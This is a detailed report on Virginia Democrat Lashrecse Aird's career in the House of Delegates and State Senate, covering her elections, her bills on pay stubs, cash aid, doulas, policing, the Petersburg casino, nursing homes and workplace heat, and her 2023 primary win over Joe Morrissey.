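# Lashrecse Aird's career in the Virginia House of Delegates and State Senate

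## How did Aird reach the House of Delegates, and what did she do there?

Lashrecse Aird is a Democratic politician from Petersburg, Virginia. She served in the Virginia House of Delegates from January 2016 to January 2022. She lost her seat by 512 votes in the 2021 election and returned to office in January 2024 as the state senator for the 13th District.

The House and the Senate make up the General Assembly, Virginia's legislature. The House has 100 members, who serve two-year terms, and the Senate has 40, who serve four-year terms. Elections for both fall in odd-numbered years. Petersburg is a majority-Black city of about 33,000 people, south of the state capital, Richmond. The city is poor, and its government nearly ran out of money in 2016, Aird's first year as a delegate.

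### From staff job to open seat

Aird earned her bachelor's degree in 2008 from Virginia State University, a historically Black public university across the river from Petersburg. As a student she interned for Rosalyn Dance, then Petersburg's delegate, and she joined Dance's staff after graduating. According to Vote Smart, a non-profit that collects politicians' biographies, she was Dance's chief of staff until 2012 and then an administrator at Richard Bland College, a public college nearby. She became chair of the Petersburg Democratic Committee in 2014 and joined the city's planning commission in 2015. Vote Smart also lists a 2011 master's degree in public administration, but neither of her official biographies, the Virginia House of Delegates' *Lashrecse D. Aird* and the Senate of Virginia's *Lashrecse D. Aird*, includes it.

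Joe Preston held the 63rd District seat in the House between Dance and Aird. He won it with 1,213 votes in a January 2015 special election, after Dance had moved up to the Senate. Within months he was also running for Dance's new seat, but he lost the June primary 62% to 38%, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *State Senate District 16*. Joe Morrissey, whom Aird would beat in 2023, tried to enter the same primary but failed to qualify for the ballot. Preston's Senate bid left his House seat open. The district then included Petersburg, parts of Chesterfield, Dinwiddie and Prince George counties, and part of the city of Hopewell.

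Five Democrats competed for the nomination on 9 June 2015. Aird won with 1,975 votes, or 40.16%, which was enough because Virginia holds no runoffs. Larry Brown received 1,038 votes, Gerry Rawlinson received 1,024, and the other two candidates received fewer. *House of Delegates District 63*, from the nonpartisan Virginia Public Access Project, shows that Aird spent $20,165 and Rawlinson spent $19,883, so money doesn't explain her lead over him.

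No Republican ran that November, nor in 2017 or 2019. Rawlinson challenged her again in the 2017 primary and lost by 5,062 votes to 1,958, and Aird then won 95.11% of the general election vote against only write-ins. She had a harder race in 2019 against Larry Haake, an independent, who held her to 55.04% although she outspent him by $314,048 to $33,927. According to the Virginia Public Access Project, Aird won Petersburg by 5,830 votes to 864 but lost every other part of the district, and Haake led by almost 2,500 votes outside the city. The district's boundaries had changed by then to include all of Dinwiddie County, which he narrowly carried.

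Aird was 29 years and four months old when she first won election to the House. She was not the youngest woman ever to do so, although that claim appears on her campaign site, Aird for Delegate, and in the Democratic Party of Virginia's *DPVA Chair Susan Swecker Congratulates Delegate Lashrecse Aird on Reelection* (2019). Helen Ruth Henderson, a teacher from the state's mountainous southwest, won a House seat in 1927, according to the Dictionary of Virginia Biography's *Helen Moore Timmons Henderson*, an entry on her mother, who had been a delegate before her. Henderson was a few months younger than Aird when she won, having turned 29 in the month of the election; the dictionary's *Helen Ruth Henderson* gives her date of birth as 9 November 1898.

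### Committees, and how a bill becomes law

The Speaker of the House assigns members to committees. Aird's first committees were General Laws; Health, Welfare and Institutions; and Finance, which deals with taxes. In 2017 the Speaker, Republican William Howell, moved her from Finance to Appropriations, which writes the House's version of the state budget and examines other bills that would cost the state money. This was a good posting for a Democrat in her second year. Within Appropriations she worked on the subcommittees for schools and for health and human resources. She stayed on Appropriations and the other two committees until she left the House.

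A bill's chief patron introduces it and is its main sponsor, and other legislators can sign on as co-patrons. Aird was a co-patron of other delegates' bills that became some of the best-known Virginia laws of the period, including the Clean Economy Act of 2020, which set the state on a path to carbon-free electricity, and the Voting Rights Act of Virginia of 2021. The 2021 law that brought domestic workers under the state's Human Rights Act was also another delegate's bill, led by Marcia Price.

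Aird's pay-stub bill, HB 2664, is a good example of how a bill moves through the legislature. *HB 2664 Wage payment statements* (2019), from Virginia's Legislative Information System, lists the dates. Aird introduced the bill on 11 January 2019. The House Committee on Commerce and Labor amended it and backed it 17–0, and the full House passed it 99–0 on 5 February. The Senate amended it again and passed it 40–0, so it went back to the House, which accepted the Senate's version. It then went to the governor, Ralph Northam, a Democrat.

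Governor Northam returned HB 2664 to the legislature with amendments instead of signing or vetoing it. Virginia legislators vote on a governor's amendments at a one-day session some weeks later, and on 3 April both chambers accepted these without a single vote against. The Virginia Interfaith Center for Public Policy's *A Victory for Workers in Virginia* (2019) had prematurely announced a week earlier that he had signed the bill. New laws in Virginia usually take effect on 1 July, but this one gave employers until 1 January 2020.

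Few of her early bills became law. The Virginia Public Access Project's *Lashrecse Aird* lists seven ordinary bills that, judging by their numbers, date from the 2018 session, when Republicans held a narrow majority in the House. Five died, including one to let people aged 65 or older vote absentee. The two that became law dealt with residency rules for a local airport authority and trade secrets in transport department records. Democrats won both chambers in November 2019, and most of the laws she is known for passed in the next two years.

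### Wages, cash aid and doulas

Before HB 2664, an employer had to give a worker a written statement of gross pay and deductions only if the worker asked for one. The new law required employers to provide a statement every payday, on paper or online, that also showed the employer's name and address, the hours worked and the rate of pay. Farm employers stayed under the old rule. Frank Wagner, a Republican senator, carried an identical bill in the Senate, which may help explain the lopsided votes.

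The following year Aird brought HB 689, which narrowed the pay-stub requirement, though the bill is sometimes credited with creating it. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, said the duty to report hours had caused months of confusion. Under HB 689, pay stubs must show hours only for employees whose pay depends on the hours they work and for salaried employees who earn less than the federal threshold for exemption from overtime pay.

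Two of her bills widened Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the programme through which states pay cash to poor families with children. Under the old rules, an 18-year-old still at school qualified for TANF only if likely to graduate before turning 19, which excluded pupils who had fallen a year behind. HB 2005 (2019) dropped the graduation test and required only full-time study, according to the summary in LegiScan's *VA HB2005* (2019).

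The other, HB 690 (2020), repealed Virginia's "family cap", which had denied families already on TANF an increase in their payment when another child was born. The Commonwealth Institute, which campaigned for the repeal, traced the cap to racist stereotypes about Black women. The bill passed the Senate 38–2, as Plural Policy's *HB 690* (2020) shows, and took effect that July.

Aird worked less on health in the House than she later did in the Senate, but HB 687 (2020) is still in use. It created Virginia's first state certificate for doulas, who give women physical and emotional support during pregnancy, at birth and in the months afterwards, but are not medical staff. The bill also set up a public register and reserved the title "state-certified doula" for certificate holders. The certificate is much weaker than a licence, because the Code of Virginia's *§ 32.1-77.1. State-certified doulas;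 certification* (2020) still allows anyone to work as a doula without it. The Virginia Department of Health's *Doula State Certification* gives the department's aims as better birth outcomes and an end to racial gaps in maternal and infant deaths. The detailed rules were not ready until January 2022.

### Criminal records and policing

One of the bills that failed in 2018 would have limited what state agencies and local governments could ask job applicants about criminal convictions. Aird tried again in 2020 with HB 757, which covered only state agencies, and it passed. With some exceptions, those agencies may no longer ask about arrests, charges or convictions on job application forms.

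She tried to do the same for college admissions that year, but a Senate committee killed the bill, HB 1322, by 8 votes to 6. The 2021 version, HB 1930, passed the House 58–42 and the Senate 21–18, according to LegiScan's *VA HB1930* (2021). Public colleges had been free to ask applicants about their criminal history and to reject them because of it. They may no longer ask the question on their own forms. The shared forms that many students use, which other organisations run, can still include it, but a college may not reject someone *solely* because of the answer.

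The word "solely" leaves colleges some room, and the Code of Virginia's *§ 23.1-407.1. Admissions applications; criminal history* (2021) contains other limits. Law schools may ask applicants about their criminal history, because a record can keep a graduate from becoming a lawyer. A college that requires all its students to train as military officers, in practice the Virginia Military Institute, may also ask. Any public college may ask once it has admitted a student, and may withdraw the offer if it decides that the record points to a threat to the campus. The Governor of Virginia's *Governor Northam Acts on Budget, Remaining Bills from 2021 Special Session* (2021) left out these limits and described a flat ban on denying admission over criminal history. The law took effect on 1 January 2022, eleven days before Aird left the House.

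Her two policing bills drew more attention outside Virginia. HB 5099, from a special session in 2020, banned no-knock warrants, which let officers enter a home without announcing themselves. It is called "Breonna's Law" after Breonna Taylor, whom police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot dead in her home that March while carrying out such a warrant. Officers in Virginia must now wear recognisable uniforms and announce who they are and why they have come, loudly enough for people inside to hear. Senator Mamie Locke sponsored the Senate bill. Virginia was the third state to ban no-knock warrants and the first to do so after Taylor's death, according to the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Northam Signs "Breonna's Law"* (2020).

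HB 2031 (2021) restricted local police use of facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with a database of faces. Aird, a Democrat, wrote it after *The Virginian-Pilot* reported that gang detectives in Norfolk had been using the technology, according to Campus Safety's *Virginia Lawmakers Ban Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2021). Her draft let a city or county government give its police permission. The Progress-Index (2021) reported that Ryan McDougle, a Republican senator, had the bill tightened so that only the General Assembly could do so, and that the final House vote was 99–1. The state police were exempt throughout, and Northam's amendment exempted airports.

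The ban took effect in July 2021, but in April 2022, after Aird had left office, Virginia replaced it with a law that lets local police use the technology under conditions. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) calls the replacement the strictest such law in the country and criticizes the original ban for passing with little review. The association represents companies that sell security equipment, so it had an interest in the change. But most members of both parties supported the new law, including every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus.

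### Solar panels and water

HB 2741 (2019) created a Clean Energy Advisory Board to design a pilot programme of loans and rebates for solar panels on the homes of people with low or moderate incomes. Legislators kept the bill's structure but removed its funding, Virginia Mercury (2019) reported, so the board began with an empty fund to run. When members first met, they had until July 2022 to design and carry out a programme, according to Canary Media's *Virginia board looks to bolster solar opportunity for low-income residents*. Aird enlarged the board with another bill in 2020. The board outlived its deadline, and the Code of Virginia (2021) still provides for it, with 17 members.

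Aird's resolution on water came out of a dispute in her home city of Petersburg, which had cut off residents who had not paid their water bills. Some of them were still without water when the pandemic arrived, which Aird called "inhumane". In May 2020 the state health commissioner had to order the city to reconnect 150 homes, according to The Farmville Herald's *House recognizes water as human right*. The following January Aird introduced HJ 538, which recognises access to clean and affordable water as a human right and states that household needs should come before those of business. The House passed it 61–33, with six Republicans in favour, according to the Associated Press' *Virginia House advances resolution on water as a human right* (2021). The Senate agreed to it in February.

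A resolution of this kind states policy. It does not go to the governor or become law, as Lazarus (2021) noted in *Va. on record* about another of Aird's resolutions that winter, which declared racism a public health crisis. HJ 538 therefore did not stop any city from shutting off a household's water. Aird acknowledged this and called the resolution a foundation, with legislation as the next step. She lost her seat before the next regular session.

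## Why did Aird lose in 2021 and win in 2023?

On 2 November 2021 Aird lost her House seat to Kim Taylor, a Republican who was new to politics, by 16,813 votes to 16,301. Aird had spent $1,522,486 and Taylor $280,584, according to the Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP). In June 2023 Aird ran for the State Senate in a different district and beat a sitting senator, Joe Morrissey, in the Democratic primary with 70% of the vote.

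### The 2021 defeat

Aird lost to Taylor by 512 votes, according to the official count in the Virginia Department of Elections' *2021 House of Delegates General Election*. Aird led by 6,339 votes in Petersburg, but Taylor led by 3,583 in the district's part of Chesterfield County and by 3,268 in Dinwiddie County. The two tied 5–5 in a small part of Prince George County. Aird would have won if about 720 more people had voted in Petersburg and split the way the rest of the city did.

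Aird's seat probably became less safe in 2019, when federal judges chose a new map for Virginia's House districts. They had ruled that the old map illegally packed Black voters into 11 districts, and the new one spread those voters out. Lazarus (2019) reported in *Federal panel selects redistricting plan for House of Delegates* that the new map added the rest of Dinwiddie to the 63rd District and removed Hopewell and almost all of Prince George County.

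Aird won on those district lines in 2019 and lost on them in 2021, although she received 3,505 more votes in 2021. Outside Petersburg, her vote rose by 1,751, but her opponent's total rose by 6,141, partly because 2021 had a governor's race and 2019 did not. Also, her 2019 opponent was an independent, while Taylor ran as a Republican in a very good year for Republicans.

Glenn Youngkin won the governorship that night, and Republicans took the other two statewide offices. They also won the House 52 to 48, a result that stood after two recounts, according to Ballotpedia's *Cordoza declared winner in Virginia House recount, confirming 52-48 Republican majority* (2021).

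Aird's vote closely followed that of Terry McAuliffe, the Democrat who lost to Youngkin. VPAP's *Election Results* (2021) shows 7,591 votes for McAuliffe in Petersburg and 7,584 for Aird. In the nine precincts of eastern Dinwiddie for which VPAP's *State Senate District 13* lists the governor's race, McAuliffe received 1,987 election-day votes and Aird received 1,995. This is good evidence that she lost because her party did badly, not because voters singled her out.

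Taylor offered another explanation, calling the result a "clear referendum" on Democratic spending and "radical policies" (The Washington Times, 2021). Vote totals can't test that, because they don't distinguish people who disliked Aird's policing bills from people who simply wanted a Republican governor. They also can't show that Aird's campaign money was wasted, since she might have lost by more without it. But she outspent Taylor five to one and still did no better than McAuliffe in the places where their votes can be compared.

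### A new district, with Morrissey in it

Virginia redraws its districts after each census. On 28 December 2021, the Supreme Court of Virginia (2021) unanimously approved new maps by two outside experts, one nominated by each party. The experts tried to keep counties whole, and their Senate map split 25 of them, down from 46 in the old map. They knew that this would force some sitting legislators into the same district, and in their memo to the court they described the treatment of incumbents as redistricting "working as intended".

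Aird announced her campaign for the new 13th Senate District on 23 March 2022. Blue Virginia, a Democratic blog, noted that day that Morrissey had not yet said where he would run. He represented the 16th District, which he had won in 2019 after beating Rosalyn Dance, Aird's former boss, in the primary. The new maps moved him to the 13th. Two other Democrats entered the race and then withdrew, so Aird was the only alternative for voters who wanted to replace him.

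The 13th suited a Democrat much better than the 63rd had. It includes the cities of Petersburg and Hopewell, the counties of Charles City, Prince George, Surry and Sussex, and parts of Dinwiddie and Henrico counties. Eastern Henrico, just outside Richmond, is the largest part, with more than 52,000 registered voters, according to The Smithfield Times' *Surry voters now have say in Morrissey reelection bid* (2023). By VPAP's estimate, McAuliffe had won 56.4% of the 2021 vote for governor inside the new boundaries, to Youngkin's 42.7%, so the winner of the Democratic primary would be the favourite in November.

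### Why one senator's view of abortion mattered

Three months after Aird entered the race, the US Supreme Court decided *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The ruling ended the constitutional right to abortion, which had existed since *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and left the matter to the states. Virginia allowed abortion until about 26 weeks of pregnancy. Governor Youngkin wanted to ban it after 15 weeks, with some exceptions, and Republicans controlled the House.

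Democrats held the Senate 21–19 at the time of the ruling. If Morrissey had voted with the Republicans, the Republican lieutenant governor, Winsome Sears, could have broken the 20–20 tie. A special election soon gave Democrats a 22nd seat, so Republicans then needed another Democrat's vote besides his.

In practice a bill had to get through a committee first. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, considered a ban almost certain to fail in the Senate's Democratic-led Education and Health Committee. A Senate panel rejected the 15-week bill on 26 January 2023, according to the American Bar Association. But all 40 Senate seats were up for election that November, and if Republicans gained even one, Morrissey could again create a tie.

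Morrissey, a Catholic, called himself "pro-life" but said the decision to have an abortion belonged to a woman "after consulting with her doctor, her partner and perhaps her spiritual adviser", The National Memo reported. He wanted a limit at the point when a fetus can feel pain. On the day of the *Dobbs* ruling, he put that point at about 20 weeks and supported exceptions for rape, incest and danger to the woman's life or health, according to Village News' *Morrissey clarifies position following overturning of Roe v. Wade*.

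How much Morrissey's abortion limit would change depended on the week he chose. The 19th (2023) reported that physicians say a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before about 27 weeks. A limit there would have changed little in Virginia, but opponents of abortion also cite fetal pain to argue for bans at 20 or 15 weeks. When a reporter from The 19th asked Morrissey where he would draw the line, he ended the call before answering. *Progressive ousts ‘pro-life’ Democrat Joe Morrissey in Virginia state Senate race* (The Hill, 2023) reported that shortly before the primary he said he would probably have opposed the 15-week ban, because he had seen no evidence of pain that early. But he had talked up his willingness to vote for one on his own radio show, according to *Aird defeats Morrissey* (Lazarus, 2023).

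Morrissey's record was mostly against abortion rights. He was the only Democratic senator to vote against a 2020 law that made abortions easier to get. In 2022 he was a co-patron of a 20-week ban introduced by Amanda Chase, a Republican, and in 2023 he was the only Democrat who did not vote for a constitutional amendment to protect abortion, according to Planned Parenthood Advocates of Virginia's *PPAV Statement on Morrissey Peddling Anti-Abortion Misinformation*. The group campaigned against him, and its list omits that in June 2022 he cast the deciding vote, 20–19, against a Youngkin amendment to stop public funding for abortions in certain cases of severe fetal abnormality.

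Aird called herself a "100% supporter of abortion rights" and used the slogan "Roe Not Joe". Her argument was mainly about power in the Senate. "Joe has held the Senate hostage on reproductive health care," she said in The Nation's *This Could Be the Most Important Democratic Primary of 2023* (2023), and she promised to be a "firewall" against Youngkin. The magazine openly favoured her. She also spoke, less prominently, about school funding, poverty and voting rights.

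### Party, money and reputation

In March 2023, all six Democratic women in the state Senate endorsed Aird over their colleague Morrissey. In a letter, they accused him of using his abortion votes "as a cudgel against fellow caucus members" and of drawing attention to himself instead of his constituents' needs. Virginia's US senators, Tim Kaine and Mark Warner, also backed Aird, as did the Legislative Black Caucus, several unions and the main abortion-rights groups, according to The Nation's *Virginia’s Pro-Choice Majority Just Ousted an Anti-Abortion State Senator*.

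Morrissey's support was more local. When he ran for Congress in December 2022, Petersburg's mayor and three councilmen stood beside him at his announcement. Axios' *Morrissey upends primary to fill McEachin's seat* (2022) reported that city officials praised him for helping to secure state money to demolish a derelict hotel. He lost the primary badly to Jennifer McClellan, a fellow state senator who had strong party backing.

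Aird spent $2,064,251 on the primary and Morrissey spent $809,479, according to VPAP. The Virginia State Board of Elections' *Large Contribution Report* (2023) shows that Democracy PAC, a political committee in Washington, gave her $40,000 eight days before the vote. Some of her ads used recordings of Morrissey talking about being "pro-life".

Voters also knew about Morrissey's past. In 2014 a court convicted him of a misdemeanour, contributing to the delinquency of a minor, over a sexual relationship with a 17-year-old who worked at his law firm and whom he later married. Northam pardoned him in January 2022. Morrissey had also lost his law licence twice. *Virginia voters oust two controversial state politicians in primary election* (Rankin, 2023) reports that his estranged wife accused him of physical abuse during the 2023 campaign, which he strenuously denied.

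Morrissey answered that Aird was a "one-trick pony" who talked only about abortion and was spending half a million dollars from a Charlottesville billionaire to flood the airwaves. He said voters were asking him about economic development and gun violence. He presented himself as a moderate in a party with no room for disagreement on abortion, and he promised a "wake-up call" to the Democrats spending money to defeat him.

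### What decided the primary

Aird won the primary by 15,297 votes to 6,557, or 70% to 30%, and carried all eight localities. These are the official totals from the Virginia Department of Elections' *2023 Senate of Virginia Democratic Primary*; many news reports give lower, incomplete counts from election night. The table also shows the November result against the Republican, Eric Ditri, from the department's *2023 Senate of Virginia Special General Election*.

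| Locality | Aird, June | Morrissey, June | Aird, November | Ditri, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles City County | 621 | 294 | 1,702 | 1,077 |
| Dinwiddie County (part) | 1,317 | 764 | 3,230 | 4,092 |
| Henrico County (part) | 6,960 | 1,823 | 14,564 | 5,340 |
| Hopewell | 951 | 586 | 2,420 | 2,143 |
| Petersburg | 2,627 | 1,734 | 6,533 | 948 |
| Prince George County | 1,591 | 867 | 3,976 | 6,954 |
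| Surry County | 686 | 131 | 1,625 | 1,700 |
| Sussex County | 544 | 358 | 1,422 | 1,473 |
| Total | 15,297 | 6,557 | 35,472 | 23,727 |

More than half of Aird's lead in the 2023 primary came from Henrico, but she also won about 64% of the vote in the rest of the district. Her lowest share was 60%, in her home city of Petersburg. Morrissey's work there and the officials who vouched for him may have kept some voters on his side.

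Morrissey's older scandals can't explain the defeat by themselves, because voters had returned him to the House in 2015 while he was serving his jail sentence and elected him to the Senate in 2019. The abuse allegations were new and may have cost him support. But he had lost heavily to McClellan before the 2023 campaign began, which suggests that he was already weak with Democratic primary voters.

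Aird's spending advantage probably helped her more in the primary than it had in 2021. Most people in a general election vote for their party's candidate, which makes them harder to sway with advertising. Both primary candidates were Democrats, so voters had more reason to pay attention to what each said about the other. But money alone is a poor explanation for a 40-point win. Aird spent two and a half times as much as Morrissey, and she had lost to Taylor despite spending five times as much.

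The new maps hurt incumbents. Five senators lost primaries that day, the most in 24 years by VPAP's count. One was Chap Petersen, a northern Virginia Democrat who had angered liberals by giving Youngkin a key vote to end school mask mandates. His defeat suggests that Democratic primary voters were also punishing senators for cooperating with the governor on issues other than abortion.

Abortion was still probably the most important cause. Morrissey had opposed abortion for years without losing his seat over it, but *Dobbs* made his position a practical threat to Virginia's abortion law. It also gave party leaders and donors a reason to unite behind one challenger, so the effect of the issue can't be separated from the effects of the endorsements and money it attracted. No available voter survey shows how many people chose Aird because of abortion and how many were simply tired of Morrissey.

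### The November election

Aird beat Ditri by 35,472 votes to 23,727, or about 60% to 40%. She lost four rural counties: Prince George by 2,978 votes, Dinwiddie by 862, Surry by 75 and Sussex by 51. She led by a combined 14,809 votes in Henrico and Petersburg, more than her districtwide margin of 11,745. The primary and general electorates were very different in Surry, where she won 84% of the vote in June but narrowly lost in November.

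Aird's share of the vote rose from 49% in 2021 to 60% in 2023, but she ran in different districts, so the 11-point rise does not measure a change in her popularity. The 13th Senate District excludes the Chesterfield precincts where she had trailed by 3,583 votes, includes only part of Dinwiddie, and takes in a large Democratic area in Henrico that had never been in her House district. Petersburg is the only locality that was entirely in both districts. Her share there rose only from 86% to 87%, and she received 1,051 fewer votes in the city in 2023 than in 2021.

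Taylor also won in November 2023. She held her House seat by 53 votes after a recount, in a redrawn district that joined Petersburg to Prince George, Dinwiddie and Surry counties but did not include Henrico, 13News Now reported.

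## What has Aird worked on in the Senate?

Aird's main laws since January 2024 have let Petersburg vote on a casino, allowed the state to fine nursing homes for lesser violations, paid for more doula visits and required a rule to protect workers from heat. She also introduced the 2026 bill to allow retail cannabis sales. In February 2026 she became a committee chair and joined the committee that writes the Senate's version of the state budget.

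### Committees

Lists of Aird's committees differ because her posts changed on 20 February 2026, in the middle of the session. She became chair of Local Government and joined Finance and Appropriations that day, according to her office's *Senator Aird Statement on Appointment as Chair* (2026). Other senators also changed committees then, The Cavalier Daily (2026) reported. Senator Adam Ebbin had just left the Senate to work for Governor Abigail Spanberger.

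The table compares a Virginia Public Access Project list from earlier in the session with the Virginia Senate's *2026 Session—Senate Committees*, dated 23 February 2026.

| Committee | Early 2026 | From late February 2026 | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Government | Member | Chair | Powers and charters of cities, counties and towns |
| Finance and Appropriations | Not a member | Member | Taxes, the budget and bills that cost money |
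| Rules | Not a member | Member | Studies and the Senate's own procedures |
| Education and Health | Member | Member | Schools, colleges and health care |
| Transportation | Member | Member | Roads, vehicles and public transport |
| General Laws and Technology | Member | Not a member | Gambling, housing, technology and state agencies |
| Courts of Justice | Member | Not a member | Criminal law, courts and judges |

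As chair of the Local Government Committee, Aird has a large say in which bills it hears and when. Virginia's cities and counties have only the powers that the state gives them, so they often need the legislature's permission for small changes. In 2026, for example, Aird introduced bills to amend the charters of Hopewell and of Waverly, a town in Sussex County.

Finance and Appropriations is probably the more powerful post. Bills that would cost the state money usually go there after another committee approves them, and many get no further. In 2025 the committee stopped a bill to speed up Medicaid coverage for pregnant women and another to have Medicaid pay community health workers, according to Moore (2025), in *Health Equity*. Aird had done similar work on the House Appropriations Committee. She said she would use the new seat to make life in Virginia more affordable.

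The Rules seat probably came with becoming a chair, since the chairs of all 11 standing committees sit on Rules. She lost her early say over gambling and technology bills when she left General Laws and Technology. She still sits on the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a standing group of delegates and senators that studies technology and recommends bills but can't pass them. The Senate of Virginia also lists her on commissions for women's health, behavioural health and the move to a retail cannabis market.

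Senate Democrats elected Aird vice chair of their caucus in April 2026, when she was already its policy chair. Atkinson (2026) reported in *Aird named vice chair of Senate Democratic Caucus* that she will help plan strategy and find candidates for the November 2027 Senate elections. Her own seat is also up for election then.

### The Petersburg casino

Virginia legalised casinos in 2020, but only in five cities with weak economies, and only if each city's voters agreed. Bristol, Danville, Norfolk and Portsmouth agreed that year. Richmond voted no in 2021 and again in 2023, by about 62% to 38%. The Richmond Free Press' *Voters reject casino bid a second time* reports that Petersburg's mayor, Sam Parham, "jumped for joy" at the 2023 result because he wanted his city to take Richmond's place. Earlier that year, the legislature had turned down an attempt to make that switch by Joe Morrissey,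 then the area's senator.

Aird introduced SB 628 on 10 January 2024, her first day as a senator. The bill replaced Richmond with Petersburg on the list of cities eligible for a casino and made any city that rejected one wait three years before voting again. Louise Lucas, who chairs Finance and Appropriations, joined her as a chief patron, and the Senate passed the bill 29–10 in February.

The House then added a re-enactment clause, so the law would take effect only if the General Assembly passed it again at a later session. This would have delayed the law until 2025 and ruled out a local vote in November 2024. The House passed this version 78–18 on 7 March, and the Senate accepted it 24–16 the same day, according to VPAP's *Casino gaming; eligible host cities*.

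Youngkin returned the bill with an amendment that removed the clause. Bruce Smith, a former American football star who hoped to build the casino with The Cordish Companies of Baltimore, publicly pressed House Speaker Don Scott to accept it. Smith argued that delay was costing Petersburg money and jobs. On 17 April the Senate agreed to the amendment 32–8 and the House 80–19.

"I made a promise to give my community this opportunity, and today I delivered," Aird said in a statement quoted in Virginia Business' *Petersburg casino referendum could take place in 2024* (2024). Three days earlier, she had hosted a public meeting where the five developers competing for the casino project presented their plans. The city later chose Cordish and Smith.

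Petersburg approved the casino in November 2024 with 81.6% of the vote (10,650 to 2,401), according to the Virginia Department of Elections. The highest share in the four cities that voted in 2020 was 71%, in Bristol, as reported in The Richmonder's *Petersburg approves the casino that Richmond rejected*.

A temporary casino opened in January 2026 with 900 slot machines and 30 table games, according to Virginia Business' *Petersburg rolls out temporary Live! Casino* (2026). O'Connor (2026) reported in *Virginia's $600M Casino Resort in Petersburg Tops Off* that the casino's own revenue for the year had passed $100 million by the end of August.

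The permanent resort next door is still under construction. Builders placed the last steel beam on its 12-storey hotel on 8 October 2026, and the developers plan to open it in late 2027. Forecasts of permanent jobs range from 1,400 to 1,600. Another forecast puts the regional benefit at $2.8 billion over ten years, but it's too early to test any of these numbers.

### Nursing homes

Before 2025, Virginia's health department inspected nursing homes but relied on the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) to punish them. CMS usually penalised a home only if a violation had harmed someone. Aird's SB 1383 gave the state health commissioner power to act on less serious violations. The department had proposed the change, and Republican delegate Otto Wachsmann sponsored an identical bill in the House.

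SB 1383 passed 40–0 in the Senate and 96–0 in the House, and Youngkin signed it on 19 March 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Nursing homes; establishes procedures for implementation of sanctions, civil penalty*. The bill was much weaker by then. The first version allowed fines of up to $100,000 and let the department refuse to renew a home's licence based on inspection findings. The Virginia Health Care Association, which lobbies for the industry, pushed for changes. Legislators cut the maximum fine to $10,000 and dropped the power over renewals.

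Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 32.1-27.3. Sanctions; civil penalty*, the commissioner must first require the home to follow a plan of correction. If that fails, the commissioner can put the home's licence on probation or fine it up to $500 per violation per day, with a limit of $10,000 for a series of related violations. The home must get notice and a chance to be heard. The state must also give CMS 60 days to act first, and must refund a fine if CMS later punishes the same violation.

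Joanna Heiskill, who campaigns for nursing home residents, called the final bill "watered down". In an interview for WTVR's *New nursing home oversight laws will 'finally' give Virginia power to hold* (2025), Aird replied that the state had gone from having no ability to respond to having "full power to respond in real time". She described the state's earlier position fairly but exaggerated its new power, given the waiting periods in the law.

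The law also applies only to violations found in a state inspection within the previous 24 months. WTVR cited federal data showing that 68% of Virginia's nursing homes were overdue for an inspection, the third-highest rate in the country. A separate 2025 law raised licence fees, unchanged since 1979, to pay for seven more inspectors. Wachsmann said this was "better than what it has been" but would not say seven was enough. The new penalties could not take effect until the state Board of Health wrote regulations, which WTVR expected to take nine to twelve months.

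### Doulas and a child tax credit

As a delegate, Aird had created Virginia's certificate for doulas. Her SB 1418 (2025) increased the number of doula visits paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to ten, with four during pregnancy and six in the year after birth. Medicaid already paid for up to four visits in the six months after birth, according to the Virginia Department of Medical Assistance Services, which runs the programme. News reports sometimes described the change as extending coverage to the months after birth.

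The bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the House 87–9. Youngkin supported doulas, but his amendments replaced "birthing people" with "birthing women" and removed a reference to "culturally appropriate and individualized care". Aird called the second change frustrating. She said the governor's attention to gendered language was "distracting from what really matters", according to Virginia Mercury's *Youngkin signs several maternal health bills, tweaks another on unconscious bias training* (2025).

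The Senate rejected the amendments on 2 April by 21 votes to 19. This risked a veto, because it sent the original bill back to Governor Youngkin. He vetoed another maternal health bill, which would have required medical staff to train in unconscious bias, after legislators refused his changes to it. But he signed Aird's bill on 2 May, according to Plural Policy's *Postpartum doula care; DMAS to amend state plan for medical assistance services*.

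Her child tax credit bill, SB 1378, failed in the same session. LegiPlex's *Virginia Senate Bill SB1378* lists no step after she introduced it on 13 January. Democratic delegate Kathy Tran's House bill with the same title also died. Tran's bill would have given families with incomes of up to $100,000 a $300 credit for each child under 12, according to VPAP's *Child tax credit; Virginia adjusted gross income*. Most families could have received the money even if they owed less state tax than the credit was worth.

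### Abortion

None of the 2026 bills that VPAP lists under Aird's name is about abortion, but her campaign promise to block new abortion limits depends more on her votes than on her own bills. Her seat on the Education and Health Committee gives her an early vote on any ban. Her office still describes her as a champion of "reproductive healthcare access".

Virginia did not adopt an abortion ban in Aird's first two sessions. WHRO (2025), a public broadcaster, called it the only Southern state where abortion was still legal in July 2025. More than 1,600 people from Florida had travelled to Virginia for abortion care the year before.

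### Heat, teachers and other bills of 2026

Aird's SB 288 requires the state's Safety and Health Codes Board to write a rule protecting indoor and outdoor workers from heat illness. The House passed the bill 61–34 on 27 February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Protection of employees; standards for heat illness prevention, report*. Negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a final text in March. Spanberger signed it on 13 April, along with an identical House bill by Phil Hernandez.

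The rule must require employers to provide drinking water, rest breaks, and shade or a cooled space. They will also have to train staff, plan for emergencies and let workers adjust to heat gradually, according to Safety+Health's *Virginia law paves the way for a heat illness prevention rule*. Eight other states already have similar standards, according to McGuireWoods' *OSHA Extends Workplace Heat Program and Adds Industries Subject to Inspections*.

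Workers will have to wait for these protections, because the board has until 1 May 2028 to adopt the rule. It also has important details to settle. For example, the Virginia Department of Labor and Industry's *Virginia's Heat Illness Prevention Standard* describes access to shade or a cooled space as a requirement "when practicable", and the requirement could be strict or lenient depending on how the board defines that phrase.

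Aird's SB 284 proposed a timeline and a process for raising teachers' salaries to at least the national average. VPAP's list from early in the session shows the bill still in the Senate, and its final outcome is unclear. Another of her education bills, SB 498, which removed the expiry date of the state's Commission on School Construction and Modernization, passed the legislature.

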